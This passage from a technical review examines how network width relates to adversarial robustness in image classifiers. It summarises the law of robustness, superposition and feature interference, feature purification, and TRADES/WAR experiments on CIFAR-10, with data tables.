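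The main proof of the law is for squared error, but adversarial training normally uses cross-entropy. *A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2024) extends the law to a family of losses that includes both, and to networks with several outputs. The √(nd/p) scaling is unchanged, but the general bound is divided by the number of outputs, so it is ten times weaker for ten classes. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) has a version for classifiers, whose output jumps from one class to another and so has no useful Lipschitz constant. A classifier with too few parameters for its n and d can still fit the training data, but either the scores behind its decisions change steeply or its confidence in those decisions is weak. Avoiding both takes on the order of nd parameters.

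### Robust fitting and robustness on new inputs

All these results concern the training set, but robust networks fail mostly on new images. *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network with order nd parameters can robustly fit any well-separated training set. For some distributions, though, a network that is also robust on new inputs needs a number of parameters exponential in d, even if the classes are linearly separable. If the data lie on a k-dimensional surface, the number is exponential in k instead.

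Li and colleagues conjectured that limited expressive power, rather than the training algorithm, causes the drop in robust accuracy on test images. Their theorem shows only that this can happen for the hardest distributions. On CIFAR-10, training on extra images made networks more robust without changing their size, so those networks had not reached the limit of what they could represent. Gao and colleagues noted that extra capacity helps much less on new inputs than on the training set.

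*Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) connects the law directly to new inputs. It starts from the fact that no function can have an expected error on new data below the noise level. A function that fits its training data below that level therefore has a higher error on new data than on its training data. If its Lipschitz constant times the radius is small, an attack can raise its training loss only slightly, so the gap remains under attack. A smooth function that has memorized noise can thus look robust on the training set and still have a high robust loss on new data.

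They derived lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant from this gap. For the whole class of smooth functions, the bound is of order n^(1/d), as in the work of Wu and colleagues, and the radius does not change its order. For functions with a small robust loss, the bound weakens as the radius grows. Neither bound includes the number of parameters. More and colleagues note that it would enter only with further assumptions such as isoperimetry, so their result gives no reason to expect a larger network to be more robust on new data.

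### Width in proofs that training succeeds

Even when a network is large enough to represent a robust solution, training may fail to find it. Another group of theorems shows that adversarial training finds one if the network is extremely wide. These proofs rely on width itself. In a very wide network, each weight has to move only slightly to change the output, so the output stays almost linear in the weights throughout training. With a convex loss, training then resembles online learning, in which a learner updates its weights against a sequence of examples chosen by an adversary, which can be PGD. Gradient descent does nearly as well in this setting as the best fixed weights would have done, whatever examples the adversary chooses.

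With this argument, Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training of a deep ReLU network comes within τ of the lowest robust loss available near the starting weights. The proof requires a width of at least order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷, where H is the number of layers and R limits how far the weights may move. Halving τ multiplies this width by 128, and doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. The theorem also requires an extra training step, which nobody uses in practice, to pull the weights back towards their starting values.

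This leaves the question of whether a good robust solution exists near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues proved that one does for a two-layer network with a squared ReLU activation and a width of about (1/τ)^(d+1). For τ = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 images, that width has more than 3,000 digits.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension for ordinary two-layer ReLU networks, and the extra step as well. They constructed the robust solution from the training points themselves, using a low-degree polynomial that is close to 1 near a given training point and close to 0 near the others. The width they need is polynomial in d and in (n/τ)^(1/γ), with

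γ = s(s − 2ε)

where s is the smallest distance between two training points of length 1 and ε is the ℓ2 radius. As the radius approaches half of s, γ falls to zero and the required width explodes. The table shows this for s = 1.2 and n/τ = 10⁶, for example 50,000 points and a target loss of 0.05.

| Radius ε | γ | (n/τ)^(1/γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.32 | 3.5 × 10⁴ |
| 0.3 | 0.72 | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 10²⁵ |
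| 0.55 | 0.12 | 10⁵⁰ |

The actual requirement is some unspecified power of the last column, multiplied by a power of d. The network width required in this proof still grows with the radius, much more steeply than the quadratic growth in the law of robustness.

These widths are sufficient for the proofs, but the proofs don't imply that narrower networks fail. Networks with a few hundred channels per layer train well at the usual radii, probably because their weights move far from their starting values and the networks learn features that the near-linear analysis leaves out. The theorems also guarantee a low loss only on the training set and only against the attack used in training. Their treatment of depth also suggests that they miss something important. In Gao and colleagues' analysis, extra layers can only make the guarantee worse, but Xie and Yuille's ImageNet networks kept gaining robustness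 as layers were added.

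## Narrow layers and interference between features

The theorems above deal only with the number of parameters in a network. Another explanation of why robust networks need width is based on what a single layer represents. Interpretability researchers often describe a layer's output as a combination of features, such as a curve, a wheel or a patch of fur. Each feature has its own direction in the space of neuron outputs, and the layer's output is the sum of these directions, weighted by how strongly each feature is present. A layer with m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to each other, so if it represents more than m features, some directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and they call the false signals it produces interference.

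Overlap does little harm when features are sparse (absent from most inputs), because overlapping features then rarely occur together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were dense, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged in a pentagon.

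### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer with two neurons represents features A, B and C by the directions (1, 0), (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). Each direction has length 1. To read off how much of A is present, the next layer projects the output onto A's direction, which gives

reading of A = A + 0.5B + 0.5C

The last two terms are interference. If only B is present, at strength 1, the reading of A is 0.5 although A is absent. The network can correct for this by subtracting 0.5 from the reading and setting negative results to zero. That works as long as features appear one at a time and never exceed 1. An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 0.1 can break the correction with small changes to several features:

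| Strength of A, B, C | Reading of A | After subtracting 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 (clean) | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0, 1.1, 0 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 0.1, 1.1, 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The attack shifts the reading by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, as with the linear classifier in the first section. That sum is 2 here, and would be 1 if A had its own neuron.

The effect is much larger in a wide layer with many features. If 200 neurons represent 401 features, the typical overlap between two features must be at least about 0.05. Each overlap is small, but 400 of them raise the sum of the weights from 1 to 21. An ℓ2 attacker gains far less, because the Euclidean length of the weights rises only from 1 to 1.4. Both figures assume that the attacker can change every feature separately. An image attacker can change only the pixels, and the earlier layers determine how far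 each feature moves.

### Vulnerability in toy models

Elhage and colleagues tested the link between superposition and adversarial examples in a larger version of their toy network. The network computes h = Wx from a list of features x and reconstructs x as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). Represented features have weight vectors of length about 1 and dropped features have weights near 0, so the sum of the squared weights divided by the number of neurons estimates the number of features represented per dimension. They made the features steadily sparser, which increased superposition, and attacked each network with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 10% of the average input norm. Vulnerability rose to more than three times that of a network without superposition and closely tracked the number of features per dimension.

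They also briefly tried adversarial training. It reduced superposition, but eliminating it took attacks as large as 80% of the input's length, and they did not pursue this further.

Changing sparsity changes the test inputs as well as the amount of superposition, so this experiment alone does not show which of them affects vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, repeated it with 100 features and 20 neurons and found the same trend, apart from a dip in vulnerability where the features formed opposite pairs. They argued that the change in the inputs should, if anything, hide the effect, since fewer active features leave an attacker fewer neurons to exploit. They then kept sparsity fixed and trained new networks on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial examples, which lowered both features per dimension and vulnerability. This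 is good causal evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition in this toy model, but weaker evidence that this reduction causes the robustness, because the trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition predicted.

A toy classifier allows a more direct test. In Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, each input value counts as evidence for one of k classes, the correct label is the class with the most evidence, and the network must pass everything through m neurons. The experimenters can therefore recompute the true label after an attack and ignore attacks that really change it. With as many neurons as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Robust accuracy at a radius of 0.2 fell steeply as the number of classes per neuron grew:

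| Width of the layer | 1 class per neuron | 2 classes per neuron | 3 classes per neuron | 4 classes per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 neurons | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 neurons | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

More classes also make the task harder, so the fall is not due only to overlap. Two other results link the attacks to overlap more closely. The best ℓ2 attack from class s to class t can be derived exactly for this network. It changes each input in proportion to the overlap between that input's direction and the difference between the directions of t and s. The changes that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about zero for random changes. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others during training, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

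Robustness depends on the arrangement of the feature directions as well as their number. Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an attack tries to change the prediction from class 1 to class 2. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), it overlaps equally with both, so changing class 3's inputs doesn't help the attack. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, −0.71), lowering its inputs helps a great deal. Both cases put three classes in two dimensions, so they have the same number of features per dimension. Differences in arrangement may be why some of Gorton and Lewis's networks were more robust than their features per dimension suggested.

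### The cost in accuracy or width

If interference causes vulnerability, a robust network has to reduce it. One obvious option for the layer with 401 features and 200 neurons is to drop 201 features, which would lower clean accuracy if those features were useful. Another is to keep them all and grow to 401 neurons, which would roughly quadruple the number of weights if every layer grew by the same factor. Elhage and colleagues noted that superposition can remain the best solution even with infinite data, so more training images would not necessarily remove the interference.

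Several CIFAR-10 results fit the interference explanation poorly. Extra images raised clean and robust accuracy without a change in network size. Gowal and colleagues found that adding layers, which makes no single layer wider, helped at least as much as adding width. Huang and colleagues improved robustness by narrowing the last stage, which should have made the features there overlap more. Interference could still be one cause among several, but these results are hard to explain if it is the main one.

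### Feature purification

Networks can also learn harmful mixtures of features when they have neurons to spare. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) studied inputs that each combine a small number of features, about k, from a dictionary of d orthogonal features. The label depends on a weighted sum of the features present. The network has two layers and more neurons than there are features, so the features do not have to overlap.

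Allen-Zhu and Li proved that after ordinary training many neurons have weights of roughly this form:

one feature + (k/d) × a weighted sum of all the other features

They call the second part a dense mixture. It builds up because each gradient descent step moves the weights in the direction that correlates best with the label on average, and that direction contains a little of every feature. With d = 10,000 and k = 27, each of the other features has a weight of only about 0.003.

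The mixture responds only weakly to a clean input, which contains too few features to activate it much, so ordinary training does not remove it. An attacker can add a little of every feature at once. For changes of a given length, the mixture then responds about √d times as strongly as it does to a clean input, or 100 times in this example, ignoring constants and logarithms. The direction of the attack does not depend on the network's random starting weights, which would explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

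At certain radii, the ordinarily trained network has almost no robust accuracy, even with unlimited data. Adversarial training from that starting point changes the weights only slightly and does not discard whole features, but it removes enough of the mixtures to make robust accuracy almost perfect. In this model, robustness does not reduce clean accuracy or require extra neurons. It requires a network that can filter out weak signals, as ReLU neurons with a threshold do. For a simple version of the task, Allen-Zhu and Li proved that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot be robust to certain ℓ∞ attacks that the ReLU network withstands. Their result supports the need for a more complex function, but not specifically for a wider layer.

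The evidence from real images is more limited. In AlexNet (an early convolutional network) and a 34-layer residual network, both trained on CIFAR-10, most neurons' weights pointed in nearly the same direction before and after adversarial training. Pictures of what the neurons respond to also became cleaner. In the residual network, robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%, but clean accuracy fell from over 80% to over 65%, a loss the theory does not predict. The small change in direction is less surprising because adversarial training started from the ordinarily trained weights.

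### Tests in image classifiers

Nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so researchers estimate superposition indirectly. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's outputs from a long list of candidate features, only a few of which may be active at once. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on the 18-layer ImageNet networks of Salman and colleagues, whose ℓ2 training radii were 0, 1, 3 and 5. When allowed the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the outputs of the more robust networks more accurately.

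Gorton and Lewis took the better reconstruction of robust networks as a sign of less superposition, and could think of no other explanation. But the robust networks' outputs may vary in fewer directions, which would make them easier to reconstruct whether or not their features overlap less. Gorton and Lewis controlled the training radius, so its effect on reconstruction is probably causal, but reconstruction is only a proxy for superposition. The experiment also does not test whether superposition makes a real network vulnerable, because they could not change superposition directly.

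They also found that PGD examples activated more autoencoder features than clean images did. In the last stage of the network, the average rose from 126 to 351. Interference would produce this increase, but other kinds of unusual images might also activate more features.

Stevinson and colleagues came closer to an intervention. They placed a narrow layer just before the output of vision transformers and varied its width, using ordinary training on CIFAR-10. When this layer had two neurons, the overlaps between the ten class directions predicted how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the source and target, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, the correlation was 0.16. Part of this result follows from the geometry, because in two dimensions an attack that moves the layer's output from one class towards another necessarily moves the other scores according to their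 overlaps. The correlation also does not measure how easily an attack succeeds.

Their accuracy figures are more informative about width:

| Neurons in the narrow layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Accuracy under PGD at 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues argued that low capacity alone does not explain vulnerability, since accuracy on corrupted images rose with width while accuracy under attack stayed low. But the same results are evidence against interference in this layer as the main cause. Ten neurons can hold ten classes without overlap, yet the widest version was hardly more robust. Its accuracy under PGD was 15% of its accuracy without an attack, compared with 20% for the narrowest version. Features may still interfere in earlier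 layers, which the experiment did not widen. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

The strongest challenge to the idea that robustness always requires less superposition comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. To measure superposition, they estimated the number of features from how evenly a sparse autoencoder's activity was spread over its candidate features, and divided this by the number of neurons. They trained networks of many widths with PGD on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. If the idea were right, the feature count should have fallen every time.

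Adversarial training's effect on the number of features depended on the network's width and the difficulty of the task. The count rose to as much as twice its original value in tasks with two classes and fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten. Single-layer networks with 8 neurons lost features, while those with 512 gained them, even with ten classes. When Bereska and colleagues widened an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, it also shifted towards gaining features.

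This contradicts the claim that adversarial training always reduces superposition. It fits better with the idea that robustness uses capacity in a layer, so a narrow network has to give up features, while a wide one can add features that help it resist attacks. A higher feature count doesn't necessarily mean more interference, because a layer with fewer features than neurons can represent them all separately. The absolute counts depend on the autoencoder's settings, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than claims about where superposition begins.

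### Fragile features in the data

An older account explains many of the same facts without superposition. Ilyas and others proposed in 2019 that images contain patterns that predict the class but can be reversed by a small perturbation, much like the weak features in the model of Tsipras and colleagues. In their account, adversarial training makes a network stop using these patterns, and attacks transfer between networks because different networks learn the same patterns from the same data.

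Their best-known experiment trained a network on images that an attack had pushed towards a wrong class, with that wrong class as the label. For example, a picture of a dog might be perturbed slightly towards "cat" and labelled "cat". The network still learned to classify ordinary images correctly, which suggests that the perturbations contained real information about the classes. Gorton and Lewis offer a different reading that also fits the result, in which the perturbation activates interfering combinations of useful features inside the network, and a network trained on it learns some of that useful structure.

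The two accounts may also describe parts of the same process. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, used the toy network of Gorton and Lewis but made 30 features strong, multiplying their values by 6, and 70 weak, multiplying theirs by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training kept all 100 features at two of those levels. Dropping features reduces superposition because fewer remain to overlap.

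The design almost guarantees this outcome. With these settings, the attack radius was roughly 1, a tenth of the average input length, while a weak feature never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any weak feature, however the network represented it. Elimadi shows that fragile features can explain the fall in superposition, but not that they do so in image classifiers.

The accounts differ on what extra width should do. If a pattern is fragile in the image itself, giving it its own neuron will not protect it, and a robust network can't use it at any width. If the fragility comes from overlap, the pattern becomes safe to use once the layer is wide enough to represent it separately. Telling the accounts apart would require changing the overlap between features in a trained classifier while keeping the features the same, and so far researchers have done this only in toy models.

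## When extra width makes predictions less stable

If a wide layer can represent more features without overlap, wider networks should be harder to attack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, found that widening a network can instead make its predictions change more often under attack, unless the experimenter also raises the regularization weight λ. (This is a different Wu from the one who studied the law of robustness without isoperimetry.)

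They started from an objective that covers most forms of adversarial training:

L(x, y) + λ · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of [ L(x + δ, y) − L(x, y) ]

With λ = 1, the two clean losses cancel, leaving plain adversarial training. Replacing the difference in square brackets with the KL divergence gives TRADES. Wu and colleagues used TRADES with λ = 6 to train two 34-layer wide residual networks, one with a widening factor of 1 and the other with a factor of 10. The wider network had a lower clean loss but a higher second term, which measures how far an attack can change the prediction.

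### Correct predictions and stable predictions

The second term corresponds to what Wu and colleagues call perturbation stability, the share of inputs whose predicted class, right or wrong, stays the same everywhere within the radius. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both correct and stable. If a network classifies 85 of 100 images correctly and gives stable predictions for 67, between 52 and 67 images are robust, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

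Wu and colleagues argued that the underlying trade-off is between clean accuracy and stability, and that robust accuracy depends on both. An untrained network that gives every image the same class is perfectly stable, and training has to break some of that stability to separate the classes. Robust accuracy cannot simply be the opposite of clean accuracy, because a network that gets every clean image wrong also has zero robust accuracy. Consistent with this argument, raising λ in their TRADES experiments always increased stability and reduced clean accuracy, while robust accuracy rose and then fell.

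The trade-off between clean accuracy and stability is not fixed. In a comparison of nine published robust models, robust self-training, which uses extra images, improved both. Separating robust accuracy into these two parts is still useful for diagnosis. For example, robust overfitting, the late fall in robust accuracy on test images, was traced mainly to a loss of stability and not to worse clean accuracy.

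### The best λ at three widths

The main experiment used TRADES on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and three runs per setting. Wu and colleagues tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD. Each cell gives clean accuracy, stability and robust accuracy, in per cent.

| λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 76.26 / 69.33 / 47.81 | 84.44 / 68.27 / 54.45 | 84.90 / 67.25 / 54.18 |
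| 9 | 73.78 / 71.92 / 48.01 | 82.77 / 70.66 / 55.34 | 84.13 / 69.08 / 55.29 |
| 12 | 72.29 / 73.33 / 47.87 | 81.59 / 72.00 / 55.61 | 83.59 / 70.18 / 55.98 |
| 15 | 70.98 / 73.79 / 47.15 | 80.69 / 72.87 / 55.49 | 82.81 / 70.87 / 55.96 |
| 18 | 70.13 / 74.63 / 47.02 | 79.97 / 73.77 / 55.43 | 82.21 / 72.04 / 56.43 |
| 21 | 68.95 / 75.17 / 46.26 | 79.25 / 74.15 / 55.31 | 81.74 / 72.11 / 56.07 |

At λ = 6, the value Zhang and colleagues recommended for TRADES, doubling the widening factor from 5 to 10 barely changed robust accuracy, which went from 54.45% to 54.18%. A one-point drop in stability offset a small gain in clean accuracy. The best λ increased with width, from 9 for the narrowest network to 12 for the middle one and 18 for the widest. With λ retuned for each width, going from a factor of 5 to 10 raised robust accuracy by 0.8 points.

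The exact best λ for each width is less certain than the trend. For WRN-34-5, every λ from 9 to 21 gave a robust accuracy within 0.3 points of the best. For WRN-34-10, λ = 18 beat λ = 12 by 0.45 points, and the three runs at each setting varied by 0.13 to 0.17 points. The results show much more clearly that λ = 6 is too low for the two wider networks, though it is about as good as any other value for the narrowest.

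A larger λ also lowers clean accuracy, so comparing widths at the same clean accuracy is fairer. WRN-34-5 at λ = 9 and WRN-34-10 at λ = 15 both classify 82.8% of clean images correctly, and the wider network is more robust by 0.6 points. So extra width helped here, but by less than a comparison of clean accuracies would suggest.

The same pattern appeared when Wu and colleagues replaced TRADES with the general objective above. A λ greater than 1 puts a negative weight on the clean loss, so lowering the loss on a clean image does little to improve the objective unless the loss on the attacked copy falls too. Early in training, PGD sometimes fails to raise the loss, so they set any negative difference between the attacked and clean losses to zero. The table shows accuracy under PGD.

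| λ | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 (plain adversarial training) | 47.99% | 50.87% | 50.12% |
| 1.25 | 49.24% | 53.10% | 51.97% |
| 1.50 | 49.11% | 54.15% | 53.25% |
| 1.75 | 48.32% | 54.36% | 53.65% |
| 2.00 | 47.44% | 54.10% | 55.78% |

The best λ again rose with width, from 1.25 to 1.75 to 2.00. For the widest network, 2.00 was the largest value tried, so the optimum may be higher. The result at λ = 2.00 is a little odd because robust accuracy jumped by 2.1 points from λ = 1.75, although clean accuracy and stability both changed by about 0.1. That could happen only if many wrong but stable predictions had become unstable, which did not happen at any other setting. Without the result at λ = 2.00, WRN-34-5 would be the most robust network in the table.

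### Wrong predictions that count as stable

The stability measure makes wider networks look worse because it also counts wrong predictions that stay the same under attack. At λ = 6, WRN-34-10's predictions were stable for 67.25% of images but robust, meaning both stable and correct, for only 54.18%, so 13.07% were stable but wrong. The network misclassified 15.10% of images, so 87% of its wrong predictions counted as stable, compared with 64% of its correct ones. This is probably because PGD raises the loss for the true class, which it can do without changing a prediction that is already wrong.

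A network that makes more mistakes therefore gets a higher stability score. Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy removes this effect and gives the share of correct predictions that survive the attack:

| Training | WRN-34-1 | WRN-34-5 | WRN-34-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 62.7% | 64.5% | 63.8% |
| TRADES, λ = 18 | 67.0% | 69.3% | 68.6% |
| Plain adversarial training, λ = 1 | 62.1% | 59.3% | 58.5% |

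Under TRADES, the narrowest of the three networks had the highest overall stability, but its correct predictions were the least stable. Increasing the width factor from 5 to 10 still made correct predictions less stable, but only by 0.7 points. Under plain adversarial training, both overall stability and the stability of correct predictions fell with width. The claim that extra width makes predictions less stable is therefore better supported for plain adversarial training than for TRADES, although most of the evidence for it came from TRADES.

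A small fall in stability is a poor reason to avoid a wider network. In a more extreme case, on ImageNet, Wu and colleagues compared two 50-layer networks trained with a fast single-step method at λ = 1. Doubling the width lowered stability from 72.29% to 70.10% but raised robust accuracy from 38.34% to 51.65%, because the wider network classified many more clean images correctly.

### Stronger attacks and other data

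Wu and colleagues also tested their TRADES networks with three other attacks. C&W (Carlini and Wagner) compares the classes' output scores directly instead of using cross-entropy. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack both come from AutoAttack.

| Data and network | λ | PGD | C&W | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-5 | 6 | 54.50% | 53.14% | 52.13% | 56.79% |
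| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 6 | 54.23% | 54.02% | 52.68% | 57.64% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 18 | 56.29% | 54.57% | 54.06% | 58.04% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-5 | 6 | 30.73% | 27.25% | 26.01% | 30.11% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 6 | 30.48% | 27.98% | 27.00% | 30.45% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 18 | 32.98% | 29.83% | 28.78% | 32.02% |

These figures weaken the finding that extra width adds no robustness at a fixed λ, which seems to depend on measuring with PGD. At λ = 6, the wider network was slightly worse under PGD but better under the other three attacks, by 0.3 to 1.0 points. Under FAB, the most effective of the four attacks in every row, doubling the width gained 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on CIFAR-100.

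Raising λ to 18 still helped the wide networks under every attack. On CIFAR-10, the gain was 2.1 points under PGD, 1.4 under FAB and 0.6 under C&W. The gain varied less on CIFAR-100, from 1.6 to 2.5 points. Of the three values in this test (6, 12 and 18), λ = 6 worked best for the narrowest networks on both datasets.

The trend was weaker for DenseNet, whose width depends on a growth rate k. Accuracy under PGD was highest at λ = 6 for the narrow version (k = 12) and at λ = 12 for the wide one (k = 64), but in both cases the next-best λ was less than 0.2 points behind. The best λ also depends on the training method. With AWP, which also perturbs the weights, WRN-34-10 had a robust accuracy of 59.01% at λ = 6, 59.34% at λ = 12 and 58.72% at λ = 18. Raising λ from 6 to 12 increased robust accuracy by a third of a point but lowered clean accuracy by 3.6 points, a trade-off few people would accept.

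### Width Adjusted Regularization

Tuning λ separately for every width takes a lot of computation, so researchers often tune it on a small network and reuse the value on a large one. Wu and colleagues argue that the best λ changes with width, but that the ratio between the clean loss and the robustness term at the end of good training stays roughly the same. Their method, Width Adjusted Regularization (WAR), therefore carries over this ratio instead of λ.

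1. Tune λ by hand on a thin network. When its training has converged, record the ratio ζ of the clean loss to the robustness term.
2. Start training the wide network with λ = 0.
3. For each batch, attack the images and compute the clean loss, the robustness term and their ratio.
4. Add 0.1 × (ζ − ratio) to λ. If the result is negative, set λ to zero.
5. Update the network's weights using the new λ.

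The thin network had a widening factor of 0.5, a best λ of 6 and a ζ of 30. Suppose a wide network has a clean loss of 0.60 and a robustness term of 0.03. The ratio of clean loss to robustness term is 20, which is below ζ, so λ rises by 1 and the next update puts more weight on stability. If the robustness term later falls to 0.015, the ratio is 40, which is above ζ, and λ drops by 1. Wider networks tend to have a lower clean loss and a higher robustness term, so their ratio is lower and λ settles at a higher value.

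The table compares WAR with reusing λ = 6 and with trying all six values of λ. Each cell gives the final λ, accuracy under PGD and total GPU hours. The totals for λ = 6 and for WAR include the 18 GPU hours spent tuning the thin network.

| Network | λ = 6 reused | Best of six values | WAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-1 | 6 / 47.81% / 30 | 9 / 48.01% / 72 | 9.12 / 48.06% / 30 |
| WRN-34-5 | 6 / 54.45% / 38 | 12 / 55.61% / 120 | 14.37 / 55.62% / 38 |
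| WRN-34-10 | 6 / 54.18% / 50 | 18 / 56.43% / 192 | 16.43 / 56.46% / 50 |

WAR matched the hand-tuned networks and, for the widest one, took about a quarter of the computation. Matching them is fairly easy, because robust accuracy changes little near the best λ. Finding a near-best λ at all three widths from a single ratio is more impressive.

A WRN-34-10 trained with WAR kept 54.73% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 53.08% for the original TRADES network of the same size. The higher λ may not account for all of this gain, because Wu and colleagues took the TRADES score from a public leaderboard and trained their own networks with a different learning-rate schedule, designed to limit robust overfitting. The 54.73% is also higher than the 54.06% that the λ = 18 network kept under FAB alone in their other tests. AutoAttack should lower accuracy at least as much as FAB alone, so the attack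 settings probably differed.

With 500,000 extra images, WAR reached 60.02% with WRN-28-10 and 61.84% with WRN-28-20, a gain of 1.8 points from doubling the width. Gowal and colleagues gained 1.5 points from the same change under plain adversarial training, without adjusting any loss weight. The two experiments differ in training and attack, but they provide little evidence that width helps only after λ is retuned.

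### A bound that grows with width

To explain their results, Wu and colleagues turned to the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. If its length stays below some limit everywhere in the ball, an attack of radius ε can raise the loss by at most ε times that limit. They proved a lemma for fully connected ReLU networks with H layers of width m under ℓ2 attacks. With high probability over the random starting weights, the gradient's length is at most of order

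√(mH)

throughout the ball. Taken at face value, this means that quadrupling the width doubles the network's sensitivity. They concluded that theory explains why wider networks are more vulnerable.

The proof splits the gradient into its value at the starting weights and the change caused by training and by moving the input. Gao and colleagues had already shown that the first part is at most of order √(mH). The second is at most of order (R/√m + ε)^(1/3) · H²√(m log m), where R/√m limits how far each layer's weights move. To keep the second part below the first, the lemma requires

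R/√m + ε ≤ c / (H⁶(log m)³)

for a small constant c. This condition is extremely strict. For 34 layers of width 640, and even with c = 1, the radius would have to be below 2.4 × 10⁻¹², while a common ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10 is about 0.5. The term R/√m makes matters worse. With R and c both equal to 1, a five-layer network would need about 10¹⁸ neurons per layer. The lemma therefore says nothing about the networks in the experiments.

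A more basic problem is that the lemma gives only an upper bound. A gradient that did not grow with width would also satisfy it, and a simple calculation suggests that the gradient does not grow with width at the start of training. For a network with one hidden layer of m neurons, this kind of theory usually gives the input weights variance 2/m and the output weights variance 1. About half the neurons are active, so each component of the gradient is a sum of about m/2 terms with variance 2/m, and its variance is about 1. With d inputs, the gradient therefore has a length of about √d at any width, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. In comparison, √m grows from 55 at 3,072 neurons to 1,000 at a million.

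The lemma also contains no λ and does not compare adversarial training with ordinary training. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence from TRADES training, where they recorded the largest input gradient over the ten attack steps and found that wider networks generally had larger gradients. But the size of a gradient does not by itself determine whether a prediction is stable. *The Price of Robustness* points out that multiplying all the output scores by a constant changes the Lipschitz constant without moving the decision boundary.

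That paper measured the distance to the decision boundary directly and found the opposite trend. It reports how far, on average, an attack has to move an image before the prediction changes, for fully connected networks with 128 to 2,048 neurons per layer and for convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, this distance grew with width and then levelled off, so extra width does not always bring the boundary closer. The result does not contradict what Wu and colleagues saw after adversarial training, because these networks used ordinary training and the fully connected ones classified only about half the CIFAR-10 test images correctly.

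### Width, depth and starting weights

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, set out to resolve the conflict between theories in which width helps and theories in which it hurts. They studied how much a network's output changes, on average, when a random perturbation moves the input. (They also call this quantity perturbation stability, but in their usage a larger value is worse.) Their first result covers lazy training, in which the weights hardly move from their starting values. For L layers of width m and a single output, the average change per unit of radius is at most of order

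√(L³m) · e^(−m/L³) + 1

with the same kind of starting weights as above. The square root grows with width, but the exponential eventually overwhelms it. With ten layers, the formula gives 287 at a width of 100, peaks at about 430 at a width of 500 and drops to 1.1 at 10,000, leaving out constants. Width therefore hurts at first, then helps, and finally makes no difference. At the enormous widths where the lemma of Wu and colleagues applies, this bound is flat while theirs continues to grow.

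Zhu and colleagues found the same rise and fall in fully connected networks on MNIST, with widths from 16 to 16,384 and depths from 2 to 10 layers. The networks were trained on ordinary images, and both the bound and the measurements concern random perturbations, which are much weaker than attacks.

In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, the effect of depth depends on the variance of the starting weights. With He initialization, where the variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to the layer, the bound grows with depth. With LeCun initialization, where the variance is half as large, the bound shrinks by a factor of 1.4 per layer, so eight more layers make it 16 times smaller. The smaller bound is a limited advantage because the output shrinks along with its response to perturbations. ReLU neurons discard about half the signal's energy in each layer, and LeCun initialization does not compensate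 for the loss. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks initialized this way are also hard to train.

Outside lazy training, the weights move far from where they started and the network learns its own features. For two-layer networks with very small starting weights, Zhu and colleagues proved that the bound on the average change falls steadily as width grows, at least early in training. Their MNIST experiments showed the same trend, and these networks were much less sensitive than lazily trained ones.

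### The curse of overparametrization

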